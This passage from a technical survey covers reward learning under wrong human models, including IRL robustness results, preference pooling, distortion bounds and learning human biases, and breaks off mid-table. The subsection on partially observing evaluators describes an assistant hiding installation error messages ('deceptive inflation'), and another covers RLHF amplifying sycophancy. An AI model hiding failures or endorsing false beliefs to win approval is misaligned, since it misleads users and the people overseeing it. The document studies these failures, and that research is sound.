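The difference between the last two columns matters in practice. Suppose three restaurants are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to a diner, who goes to them 60, 15 and 25 percent of the time because the third is nearest. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the first restaurant is best, but it also infers that the third is better than the second by about half a point. It will therefore book the best restaurant when all three are open, but if the first is closed, it will book the third instead of the second.

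The same paper proves that a learner with the wrong discount rate or the wrong dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states) is not guaranteed to infer a reward with even the right optimal policies. This holds for any human model whose predictions stay the same under the corresponding kind of reward change, including all three standard models. Even if the human model is correct, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies in an environment with a different discount rate or different dynamics.

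These results require an exact match, though Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount rate would give a similar ranking. Their 2024 paper replaces the exact match with the STARC distance. A human model is ε-robust to a given error if every reward that fits the person's real behavior under the model lies within ε of the true reward. The model must also meet this standard when it is correct, and it must be able to explain whatever the person does.

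Under this definition, the Boltzmann model is ε-robust to an error if and only if the person acts exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their true one. A large departure from the model's predictions can therefore be harmless, as when β is badly wrong, while a small departure of another kind can be disastrous.

### Why almost correct is not enough

A human model can be slightly wrong about how often a person takes each action. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model is robust to all small errors of this kind. A model is continuous if a slight change in reward only slightly changes the behavior it predicts, as in the Boltzmann model. Under that model, a diner who values one restaurant 0.01 points more than another picks it 50.25 percent of the time. If some quirk lowers this to 49.75 percent, a learner that assumes the model infers the opposite preference.

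Restricting the learner to reward functions that are large as a whole doesn't rule out gaps that seem too small to matter, such as 0.01 points, because potential shaping can make a reward function large. A reward can have huge bonuses and penalties that cancel out, with a real preference of 0.01 points underneath. A designer would have to know that the part of the reward left after removing shaping is neither too small nor too large. With that knowledge, a small enough change in the behavior of a Boltzmann-rational person would cause only a small error.

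Errors in the discount rate are worse. Suppose a person discounts by 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. The learner finds a reward R that explains the person's behavior. Because it assumes 0.99, it could equally well have chosen R + 0.99·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for any potential Φ. At the person's real discount of 0.98, however, the shaping that leaves every ranking unchanged is 0.98·Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Subtracting one from the other leaves

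0.99·Φ(s′) − 0.98·Φ(s′) = 0.01·Φ(s′)

At every step, the learner's alternative reward contains an extra 0.01 times the potential of the state the person enters. Since Φ can be as large as we like, this extra term can outweigh everything the person cares about. In the café example, the bonus of 990 points and the penalty of 1,000 no longer cancel, because at a discount of 0.98 the penalty is worth only 980 points at the moment of choosing. Stopping at the café becomes 10 points more attractive. An error of 0.0001 in the discount rate has the same effect if the potential is 100 times larger.

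Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount rate is wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions make some difference, whether one judges the inferred reward by the person's discount rate, the learner's or some third value. The worst-case guarantee is therefore no better than that of a learner that observes no one and returns a constant reward, which already guarantees a distance of 0.5.

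They prove the same for errors in the dynamics, using S′-redistribution instead of shaping. For example, a learner might think people slip on 1 percent of their steps to the right, on a floor that is never slippery. One candidate reward gives 1 point for any attempt to step right. Another takes away 1 point for a clean step and gives 199 points for a slip. Under the learner's model, both average 1 point per attempt, so it cannot choose between them. On the real floor, each step right earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 point under the second.

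### How both sets of theorems can be true

The two lines of work seem to conflict most directly over the discount rate. Hong and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the inferred reward that shrinks to zero as the discount error does, while Skalse and Abate prove that no discount error is small enough to guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The results differ because they let the learner choose from different sets of rewards.

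The person in the earlier example can reach 3 points in one step or 10 points in five, and makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1. Suppose the learner is given everything about the reward except the size of the far one. If the person's discount is 0.94 and the learner assumes 0.95, it infers a far reward of about 9.5 points, close to the true 10. Because it estimates only one number, it cannot add bonuses and penalties that cancel out. If it could assign any reward to any step, it could add such shaping without making the fit worse, and the 0.01 error in the discount would allow rewards that favor almost anything.

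Restricting the candidate rewards does not always help. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong discount no longer matters if only one transition carries any reward, but only because the discount then has no effect on which policies are best. A restriction also introduces a new false assumption if it excludes the true reward.

If a learner can choose any reward function, a good fit is not evidence that its human model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, in the model with a bonus for unpredictability, any policy that gives every action a positive probability has some reward function that explains it. The learner can therefore fit a person's behavior perfectly even when the human model is wrong. A learner with few candidate reward functions may fit badly, which warns its designer.

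The choice of distance also affects which errors count as large. For the diner who picks the better restaurant 92 percent of the time, the squared error was 0.31, but the STARC distance is zero because the learner still ranks the restaurants correctly. For the diner who is almost indifferent, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1 because the learner reverses the ranking. Sending this diner to the wrong restaurant lowers their reward by 0.01 points. Squared error suits a designer who knows what a point is worth and has to weigh it against other considerations. The STARC distance is more useful if the machine will just maximize the inferred reward, since it measures the loss as a share of the possible gain.

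Hong and colleagues' bound averages over the data a person is likely to produce, whereas a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break ε-robustness. Real people probably don't have a reward function that gives 990 points for entering a café and takes away 1,000 for leaving, and a learner that prefers simple rewards would not choose one. Skalse and Abate accept this. If the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards with probability 99 percent, and the learner picks from that set whenever it can, robustness within the set gives a guarantee that holds with probability 99 percent. It is difficult to describe such a set for human preferences and to justify the 99 percent figure.

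The negative theorems show that accuracy in the human model can't provide a guarantee for reward learning without some reliable knowledge about the reward. This doesn't mean that reward learning usually fails when the human model is slightly wrong.

### Guarantees for imperfect demonstrators

Several papers from 2026 prove positive results for cases where people do not behave as the model assumes, but each paper restricts either the reward or the kind of error.

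*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that can choose the dynamics under which a person demonstrates a task, for instance by changing the friction of the objects a robot handles. When the human model is correct, the loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. When the model is wrong, the bound on this loss gains an extra term that more demonstrations don't remove. The term is proportional to how far the person's behavior falls short of optimal. For a wrong β, it grows at most with the square of the relative error, so a 20 percent error can add up to four times as much as a 10 percent error.

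The reward has to be a weighted sum of known features, and the person must act exactly as the model predicts for some nearby reward. Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann model could tolerate this same kind of error. The nearby reward must be closer for longer tasks. Other things being equal, it has to be about 90 times closer for a task of 100 steps than for one of 10.

One nearby reward must also explain the person's behavior under all the available dynamics, and a short-sighted person's behavior may not meet this condition. Suppose the person in the near-and-far example discounts by 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.95. A far reward of 2.1 points explains the person's choices when it is five steps away, but the learner needs a value of about 4.3 when it is two steps away.

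More data can also bring a learner closer to the wrong answer. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for rewards built from known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the human model is wrong, but the error is measured from the reward that fits best under the assumed model, which may not be the person's actual reward.

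*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers a learner that can't observe the full state of the world and must estimate it from an imperfect model. Errors in those estimates bias the learned reward. The bias shrinks with the square root of the average error, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the bias requires cutting the average error to about a quarter. This result is much more favorable than the one Skalse and Abate prove for wrong dynamics. The proof again relies on curvature, meaning that the fit must get worse in every direction away from the best estimate. This excludes cases where different rewards fit the data equally well.

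Preferences are also hard to infer from people who are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what can be inferred by assuming only that the person has no regret, meaning that over time their average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy. This assumption is too weak to recover their preferences in full. A person can satisfy it by settling on the best option and ignoring the others, so their behavior doesn't reveal how the others compare. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the paper bounds the largest error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each state. But the paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every action, which someone still learning does not.

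*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a formula for human behavior with a limit, set by the designer for each demonstrator, on how far that person falls short of the best possible performance. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and if the limits are valid, the set contains the true reward.

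If one restaurant is worth 1 point more to a diner than another, and the diner picks it 73 percent of the time, the diner loses an average of about 0.27 points per visit compared with always choosing it. If the designer declares a limit of 0.3 on this loss, the learner concludes that the restaurant the diner usually picks is somewhere between 0.4 points worse and 1.1 points better than the other. That range includes the true difference, but also rewards that reverse the preference. The method's advantage is that it depends only on the size of the diner's mistakes. If the diner picked the worse restaurant 73 percent of the time because an app listed it first, the learner would still count the true reward as possible, as long as the declared limit was at least 0.73.

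Kim and colleagues prove that the set of rewards shrinks toward those that make the best policy optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy and their limits are tight. They also prove that this can happen when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrators are varied enough that every seriously wrong reward would put at least one of them over their limit. Finally, they construct data on which their own method's error can become arbitrarily small while two standard methods keep a fixed error. One is a Boltzmann-style learner that gives each demonstrator a β based on their declared limit.

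All of this depends on the declared limits being valid. If the designer declares 0.2 for the first diner, the learner concludes that the better restaurant is at most about 0.74 points better and rules out the true gap of 1 point. To set a valid limit, the designer must know how much people lose through their mistakes, measured by the reward that the learner is trying to find.

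## Errors in the model of how people compare outcomes

Chatbots learn what people want mostly from comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes RLHF as starting with a language model that learns to imitate good responses. Once there is a reward model, reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward high scores, with a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for moving away from where it started.

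The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption when it learns its scores from people's choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, has no separate reward model, but its training rule comes from the same formula.

If the assumption is true, each choice probability determines the difference between two scores, so unlimited data on every pair gives the right scores up to an added constant, which affects no decision. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this guarantee for sequences of events. If an evaluator sees everything, their choices determine the total reward of each sequence up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

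The assumption also restricts what the data can look like. If A beats B in 73 percent of comparisons and B beats C in 73 percent, A must beat C in 88 percent. The model is wrong if the data break this pattern, but it can fit the data perfectly and still produce the wrong reward.

### People who want different things

Suppose everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but 70 percent of people value response A 1 point more than response B, and the other 30 percent value B 5 points more than A. People in the first group choose A 73 percent of the time and people in the second group less than 1 percent of the time, so A wins about 51 percent of all comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled choices scores A about 0.06 points higher, even though people would be 0.8 points better off with B on average.

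The minority's strong preference barely affects the result because they already choose B more than 99 percent of the time. Even if they valued B 50 points more than A, instead of 5, A would still win 51 percent of comparisons. Asking each person the same question many times would reveal how much they cared, but pooled data may contain only one answer from each person.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the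 grant less, which slightly helps most users but greatly harms low-income students.

They prove that, if people compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The order of two responses can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, the rest rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes random errors. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70 percent and the reward model puts it first. Without C, the model would put A first. This reversal can happen even when the majority in every pair favors the response with the higher average utility.

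The learned order matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without some condition like this, no method can always recover the right order from comparisons alone. The learned order instead ranks responses by how often each wins against the others in the data. Annotators who know this may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

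### What pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a method can lose by pooling people's comparisons. They assume that each person follows Bradley–Terry with the same β and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

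The 70–30 example fits this scale if β = 5 and each person's less-preferred response has zero utility for them. The average utility is then 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 2.1.

When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

for every population and every number of responses. The proof hides one good response among many others. A small minority values it at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values it at 0 and the rest very slightly. With the right group sizes, every response wins half its comparisons against every other, so the data look like coin flips and don't reveal which response is best. At β = 5, a preference of 1 moves a person's choice probability 49 percentage points away from even odds, but a preference of 0.01 moves it by 1.25 points. Per unit of utility, the weak preference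 counts about 2.5 times as much, and this ratio is the bound.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard RLHF if training can move the model freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower figure. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. At β = 5, it guarantees people at least 39 percent of the best achievable average utility. It still makes the mistake in the 70–30 example, because A wins 51 percent of the time.

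In practice, training has to keep the language model fairly close to its starting point, and the distortion of standard RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. In a version of the paper's example, β is 5 and 96 percent of people value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 4 percent value B at 1 and A and C at 0. People choose A over B about 70 percent of the time. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model mainly learns how often each response beats C, which is 4.6 percent for B and 3.7 percent for A, so it scores B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C, training can't raise C's probability much, so it favors B, which has an average utility of 0.04, over A, which has 0.19.

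Distortion measures an average, so a method with a good bound may still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible bound to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method gives different responses to different groups, and a group's distortion can approach 1 if its members share a favorite. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires each user's group memberships, so it cannot help with differences that no recorded group reflects.

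### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A reward model can also go wrong with a single evaluator whose preferences never change, if that person sees only part of what the AI did. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator forms a belief about the rest and compares the total rewards they expect. If G(s) is the true total reward of a sequence of events s, and b(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to sequence s′ after observing o, standard training learns

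G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ b(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

where o(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens. With unlimited data, training favors whatever policy looks best to the evaluator.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the user scores a failed installation at −5 and leaving the computer alone at 0. If the log shows no error, the user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an installation failed and a 90 percent chance that nothing happened. The user therefore rates a visible failure at −5 but a hidden one at only −0.5, so the user's comparisons reward the assistant for hiding it. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for this kind of behavior, which makes the AI's results look better than they are.

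The other failure is overjustification, in which the AI makes the outcome worse for the user in order to make a better impression. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, but without a log the user doubts that it happened and values it at 3. A long log removes the doubt but wastes some of the user's time, which lowers the value to 9. Training will favor the version with the log because the user values it at 9 instead of 3, although the user would be better off without the log.

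Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to evaluators, any policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures. They assume evaluators are Boltzmann-rational, so the problem does not depend on biased choices. The learned reward still accurately measures how good behavior looks to evaluators.

A system that knows the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes infer the true total rewards. In other cases, several sets of true rewards would produce the same feedback, and a system that picks the wrong one can perform arbitrarily badly. The problem would also disappear if the evaluator knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but such an evaluator would have little need to observe the AI's behavior.

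### Judging where a path leads

Evaluators often compare short clips of behavior, and the usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot should reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point for each step. One clip shows a single step away from the treasure, and another shows two steps toward it. The first clip has the higher total, −1 against −2, but a person would naturally prefer the second because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure.

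Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return,

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

where V(s_T) is the reward the person expects to follow the clip's final state, rightly or wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability of choosing a clip depends on the difference between the two bootstrapped returns.

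If people judge this way and the learner assumes that they sum rewards, it can mistake good prospects for rewards. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 points, each step loses 1 point, and people compare single steps. They value a step that keeps the robot right beside the treasure at 8, because it loses 1 point and leaves 9 to come. They value the step that takes the treasure at 9. Rewards of 8 and 9 fit their choices perfectly, but a robot that maximized those rewards would circle the treasure forever, because two steps of circling add up to 16 and taking the treasure gives only 9. Similarly, a learner trained on people's choices between chess positions might infer that they value capturing queens for its own sake.

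Knox and colleagues proposed a different rule, in which people judge how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. The clip's regret is

Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

where V* and Q* are a perfect planner's values for states and actions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, report that in this earlier work the regret rule fitted people's choices better than summed reward did and led to learned rewards closer to people's goals.

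Modeling preferences with regret works only if people understand the environment. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, will prefer the step to the left. A learner that assumes regret, and assumes the person knows that the grid doesn't wrap around, will infer a large reward at the left edge. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the mistake to the value function V and still infer the correct reward r.

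Marklund and Van Roy prove this under two main assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined future must also follow fixed rules, and the clip's influence on it must fade over time. Under these conditions, if r and V fit all of the person's preferences between clips, r ranks complete futures correctly, even if the person's beliefs are false.

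The bootstrapped model also recovers a correct reward if people only sum rewards. But if people judge prospects, a learner that assumes they sum rewards may predict their choices between clips and still have the wrong goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction mostly disappears in current chatbot training, where people usually compare single responses. It matters more when people compare longer sequences of actions.

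### Raters who reward agreement

Bradley–Terry can also describe raters perfectly and still produce a harmful reward, if the raters prefer responses that agree with the user. The clicks behind the sycophantic GPT‑4o update contained a preference of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training enlarges it. In the ideal case, the final stage of RLHF gives a response y the probability

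π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(η·r(y))

where π₀ is the starting model and η is larger when the penalty for moving away from it is weaker. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief in 20 percent of its responses, and the reward model scores each of these 1 point above every response that corrects the user. Training with η = 1 raises the rate of endorsement to 40 percent, and training with η = 3 raises it to 83 percent.

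Sycophancy on a prompt grows exactly when endorsing responses have a higher average value of exp(η·r) than correcting ones, where r is a response's score and η is the strength of training. When η is small, this means that endorsing responses have a higher average score. With stronger training, a few responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, or almost never does, training has little to amplify.

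To relate the learned scores to raters' choices, Shapira and colleagues pair each endorsing response with each correcting one and take the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing response. They call the average of these log-odds, weighted by how often the starting model produces each response, the bias. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the bias equals the average gap in learned scores between endorsing and correcting responses. The bias can be negative even when raters prefer the endorsing response in most comparisons. If 80 percent of the endorsing responses beat corrections 70 percent of the time, and the rest beat them only 2 percent of the time, endorsing responses win 56 percent of comparisons. But they score about 0.1 points lower than corrections on average, because the lopsided losses have log-odds large enough to outweigh the more frequent narrow wins.

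When the Bradley–Terry model is false, the reward model's bias may even have the opposite sign from the raters'. In the paper's counterexample, responses a and b endorse the user's belief, while c and d correct it. Raters prefer c to b 64 percent of the time, d to c 94 percent and b to d 98 percent, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. The raters' bias toward agreement is +0.316, mostly because they prefer b to d so often. But the reward model can give each response only one score, and it puts b just 0.3 points above d, although a 98 percent win rate corresponds to a gap of 3.9. On average it scores the endorsing responses 0.066 points lower than the correcting ones, so light training would reduce sycophancy despite the raters' bias. If c and d are instead the endorsing responses, the raters favor correction and the reward model favors agreement.

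Shapira and colleagues also prove that a large enough bias guarantees a reward for agreement. If all the real and predicted choice probabilities between endorsing and correcting responses lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, a bias above ε/(δ(1 − δ)) is enough. With δ = 0.1, an average error of 3 percentage points could cancel a bias of up to 0.33, roughly the log-odds of winning 58 percent of comparisons. The guarantee is therefore weak when raters only mildly favor agreement.

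The researchers tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and had the reward models score them. On about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several new responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and reduced it on the others. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two original sets of responses, so some of the score gap may reflect a difference in style. The reward models were also smaller than many that companies use.

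### How far real comparisons depart from the model

Few studies directly measure how far real comparisons depart from Bradley–Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues come close with a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They report r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain; hidden context accounts for the rest. Their data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness.

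The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the researchers combined them and left out which standard the raters had used. A second version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The values depend on the method, but r² was lowest for the combined data in both versions, indicating that those data mixed two standards.

The mixture also changed which answers the reward model scored higher. The researchers tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 percent of the prompts, and a model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1 percent. Scoring each response by a pessimistic estimate from its range of scores lowered the rate to 13.4 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.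 These figures describe one known mixture in one dataset, so they don't show how large the departure is in the data companies use now.

### Fitting people to the model

Designers could try to make people behave more like the model they have, instead of looking for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a delivery game on a grid. A vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants first learned these values, so the researchers knew the true reward and could compare it with what a learner inferred from people's choices between short paths.

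The researchers tried three ways of getting people to compare paths by either summed reward or regret. They showed some participants each path's total reward or regret on the screen. They taught others to calculate it themselves and had them practice with feedback, and some of these participants then compared paths in a different game. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In the table, "better" means better than a control group without the intervention.

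| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention / control) | Did choices fit the rule better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
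| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

The last column is based on a visual comparison of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal play, without a significance test. In another experiment, random tunnels made the results of moves uncertain, and new questions produced no significant shift toward the rules they targeted.

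Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward in advance. Training and rewording are practical, but training made the learned reward worse in one case, so a better fit to the model is not always enough. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from sums. For example, when two paths have the same length, adding 2 points to every step changes neither the person's choice nor the fit, but it can make a vehicle that loses 1 point per move gain 1 instead, which rewards it for never finishing.

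Participants in the control groups tended to follow the regret rule without training, so for tasks like this one, changing the learner's assumption may be easier than changing the people. Neither change would help with pooled preferences, because in the 70–30 example everyone already follows Bradley–Terry exactly.

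## Learning the human model from data instead of assuming it

The failures described so far start when a designer assumes the wrong human model. The system could instead learn from data how people err, and correct for those errors when it infers what they want. This is difficult because a person's behavior depends on both their goals and their mistakes, and the system observes neither directly.

Suppose a diner picks the first of two restaurants 73 percent of the time. The Boltzmann formula fits this behavior if the first restaurant is worth 1 point more to the diner and β = 1. It fits equally well if the first restaurant is worth 1 point less and β = −1, meaning the diner tends to choose the option they like less. The formula uses only the product of β and the values, so the two minus signs cancel. Observing more visits will therefore never show which explanation is right. A machine that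 acts on the wrong one will always book the worse restaurant.

### Every reward fits some human model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They assume that the machine already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation would not help. A human model p turns a reward function R into a policy, so any pair with p(R) = π explains the person's behavior. Every possible R belongs to such a pair, because p can be the model in which the person follows π whatever they want. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever the machine then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

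Learners usually escape results of this type by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that it doesn't help here:

1. Every explanation contains a description of the behavior, because applying p to R gives π. The shortest description of π is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation.
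2. A few more lines of code turn a description of π into an explanation. For example, the person wants nothing and follows π anyway. Or the person earns 1 point for each action they in fact take, nothing for any other action, and always grabs the largest immediate reward.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

The argument about opposite goals is shorter still. Let −p be the human model that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

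(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If a learner found the correct explanation, an explanation with exactly the opposite goals would be almost as simple, because its program needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is more complex than the empty ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on this argument.

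### Objections, and what breaks the tie

Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew the correct explanation. Another objection is that the measure should also count running time, because a short program may run slowly. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this change would not rule out the empty explanations, because they take little longer to compute than the behavior itself. Requiring the human model and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the examples above, but a mixture of them, each covering some of the situations, could still meet the requirement.

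A machine might also look at how a person decides, instead of only at what they do. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and wants either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. A program that calls when her cards look strong could make the same choice on this hand as one that calls when Bob's behavior suggests he will win, although their goals are opposite. Reading Alice's program would reveal her goal, but only to someone who knows what its variables stand for, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

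The most natural objection is that people infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions they did not get from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

In the restaurant example, the weak normative assumption that β is positive is enough to conclude that the diner prefers the first restaurant. But an assumption that is true of people in general can be false in a particular case. If the diner picks the worse restaurant 73 percent of the time because an app lists it first, requiring a positive β guarantees the wrong answer. The theorem therefore allows learning how people err, provided that the designer supplies some assumption that can't be tested against the data. The practical methods differ mainly in which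 assumption they use.

### Building known biases into the model

The most direct method is to write down the biases that psychologists have found and let the learner infer which ones a person has. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their learner is given a map and a few walks that someone took across it, and it outputs a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise.

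A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days before the first payment, the two are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110. A naive discounter doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

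In the paper's main example, a naive walker sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. After seeing someone eat donuts twice and reach the cafe once by the long route, a learner that models time inconsistency assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A learner that doesn't model it infers a preference for donuts and treats the visit to the cafe as noise.

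There is little evidence that 0.59 is a good answer. The walkers were fictional, so Evans and colleagues compared the learner with 50 people who saw the same walks. Of these people, 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is consistent with an even split. People's explanations gave clearer support. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had chosen the cafe before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the two routes.

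The method fails when the real bias is missing from the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that methods of this kind also assume that the person's policy doesn't change over time.

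More recent work by Banerjee and colleagues also models limited attention. In their model, a driver plans around only some of the objects on the road, balancing the quality of the plan against the effort of considering more objects. The driver also has a habit of noticing or ignoring each type of object. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover the strength of these habits from 125 trips each. The estimates were fairly good for ice and traffic cones but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that a driver considers parked cars almost regardless of habit, so the habit rarely affects what the driver does. The most dangerous biases may therefore be the hardest to detect from ordinary behavior. In a more realistic simulator, 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover three other habits. In all these tests the learner knew the driver's true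 reward function, and inferring the reward and the habits together remains future work.

### Learning the bias from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues learn a person's biases from data instead of listing them. Their neural network takes in a map with its rewards and outputs a policy. They first train it on tasks whose rewards they know, so it can fit odd behavior only by learning how the person plans. Then they freeze the network and adjust the rewards in new tasks until its output matches what the person did there. This separates the person's rewards from their biases only if the person plans the same way in both sets of tasks.

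A second version does not need known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated perfect planners, then learns the person's bias and rewards together.

The tests used simulated people in random grid worlds. One planned perfectly and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each of the six also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann-style errors. The first version of the method received 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. The score was the share of the available true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

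| Method | Reward earned, six people without slips | Reward earned, six people with slips | Actions predicted correctly, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behavior | 87% | 47% | 61% |
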